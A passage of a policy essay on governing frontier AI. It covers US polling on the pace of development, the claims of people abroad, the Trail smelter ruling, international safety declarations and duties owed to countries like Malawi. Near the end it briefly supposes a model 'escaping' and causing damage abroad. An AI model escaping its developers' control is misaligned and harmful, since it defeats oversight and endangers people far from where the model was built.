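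Poll answers depend on how the question is worded. When the second poll asked about AI's effect on people personally, 50% said it was good for them and 49% said it was bad, which means many of the people who think AI harms society also think it benefits them. Competing with China is the administration's main reason for not slowing down, and slightly under half of the people in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important.

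People who say development is moving "too fast" could want anything from a month's delay to a permanent ban. Neither poll presented respondents with the drawbacks of waiting, such as later medicines or a smaller lead over China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to Casar's.

Polls can show that a politician is wrong to claim the public is eager to go faster, and legislators can use them to decide which questions to take up. But polls can't settle which rule to adopt, because respondents haven't had to weigh one policy against another and face no consequences for a poor answer. The 33% figure shows that many people believe they are living under a grave threat, which is itself a harm. It doesn't measure the risk of extinction, since most respondents have no special knowledge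 of it.

Even if 64% of Americans had instead said that AI was developing too slowly, that wouldn't have entitled OpenAI to endanger the other 36%, or anyone in Kenya.

### People with no vote where the developers are

More than 95% of the world's people live outside the United States. They have no vote there, and most live in countries with no frontier developer to regulate. Axios reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. According to ITPro, China has called instead for a global organisation open to every country.

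Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it. He saw that this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Others reply that only people who must obey a country's laws are entitled to vote on them. Even on that narrower view, a government must not let its companies freely harm people abroad.

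International law has long recognised this. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury of this kind in another state. The principle suits AI well, but Canada had agreed to let the tribunal decide, and the United States and China have made no such agreement about their developers.

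Twenty-one countries and the European Union called for international oversight in September, according to Stan. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November. The companies promised some independent testing, early warnings, and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed, and nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce it.

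Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to form a coalition on AI regulation. Meanwhile, King Charles invited executives to Buckingham Palace on 4 December to launch a set of principles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle, that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles aren't meant to shape regulation, so they add little to what governments agreed at Bletchley.

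Countries without a frontier developer would have more influence if they used what they do control. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and European Union members should let companies sell AI in their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. The Netherlands has a different kind of leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. But restricting sales doesn't affect models that a company uses only internally, and Malawi, which has neither a large market nor a company like ASML, would depend on richer neighbours to bargain for it.

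Developers and their governments owe people in Malawi the same limit on risk that they owe people in California. They also owe Malawians prompt warning when a model escapes, and help if it does damage there. Malawi should have a voice in any international body that sets the limit, and a real share of the gains if the risk proves worth taking. The warnings could start now, without a treaty. Washington and Beijing have agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents, and they could send the same reports to every other government, since an escaped model may reach a hospital in Lilongwe as easily as a hospital in Los Angeles.
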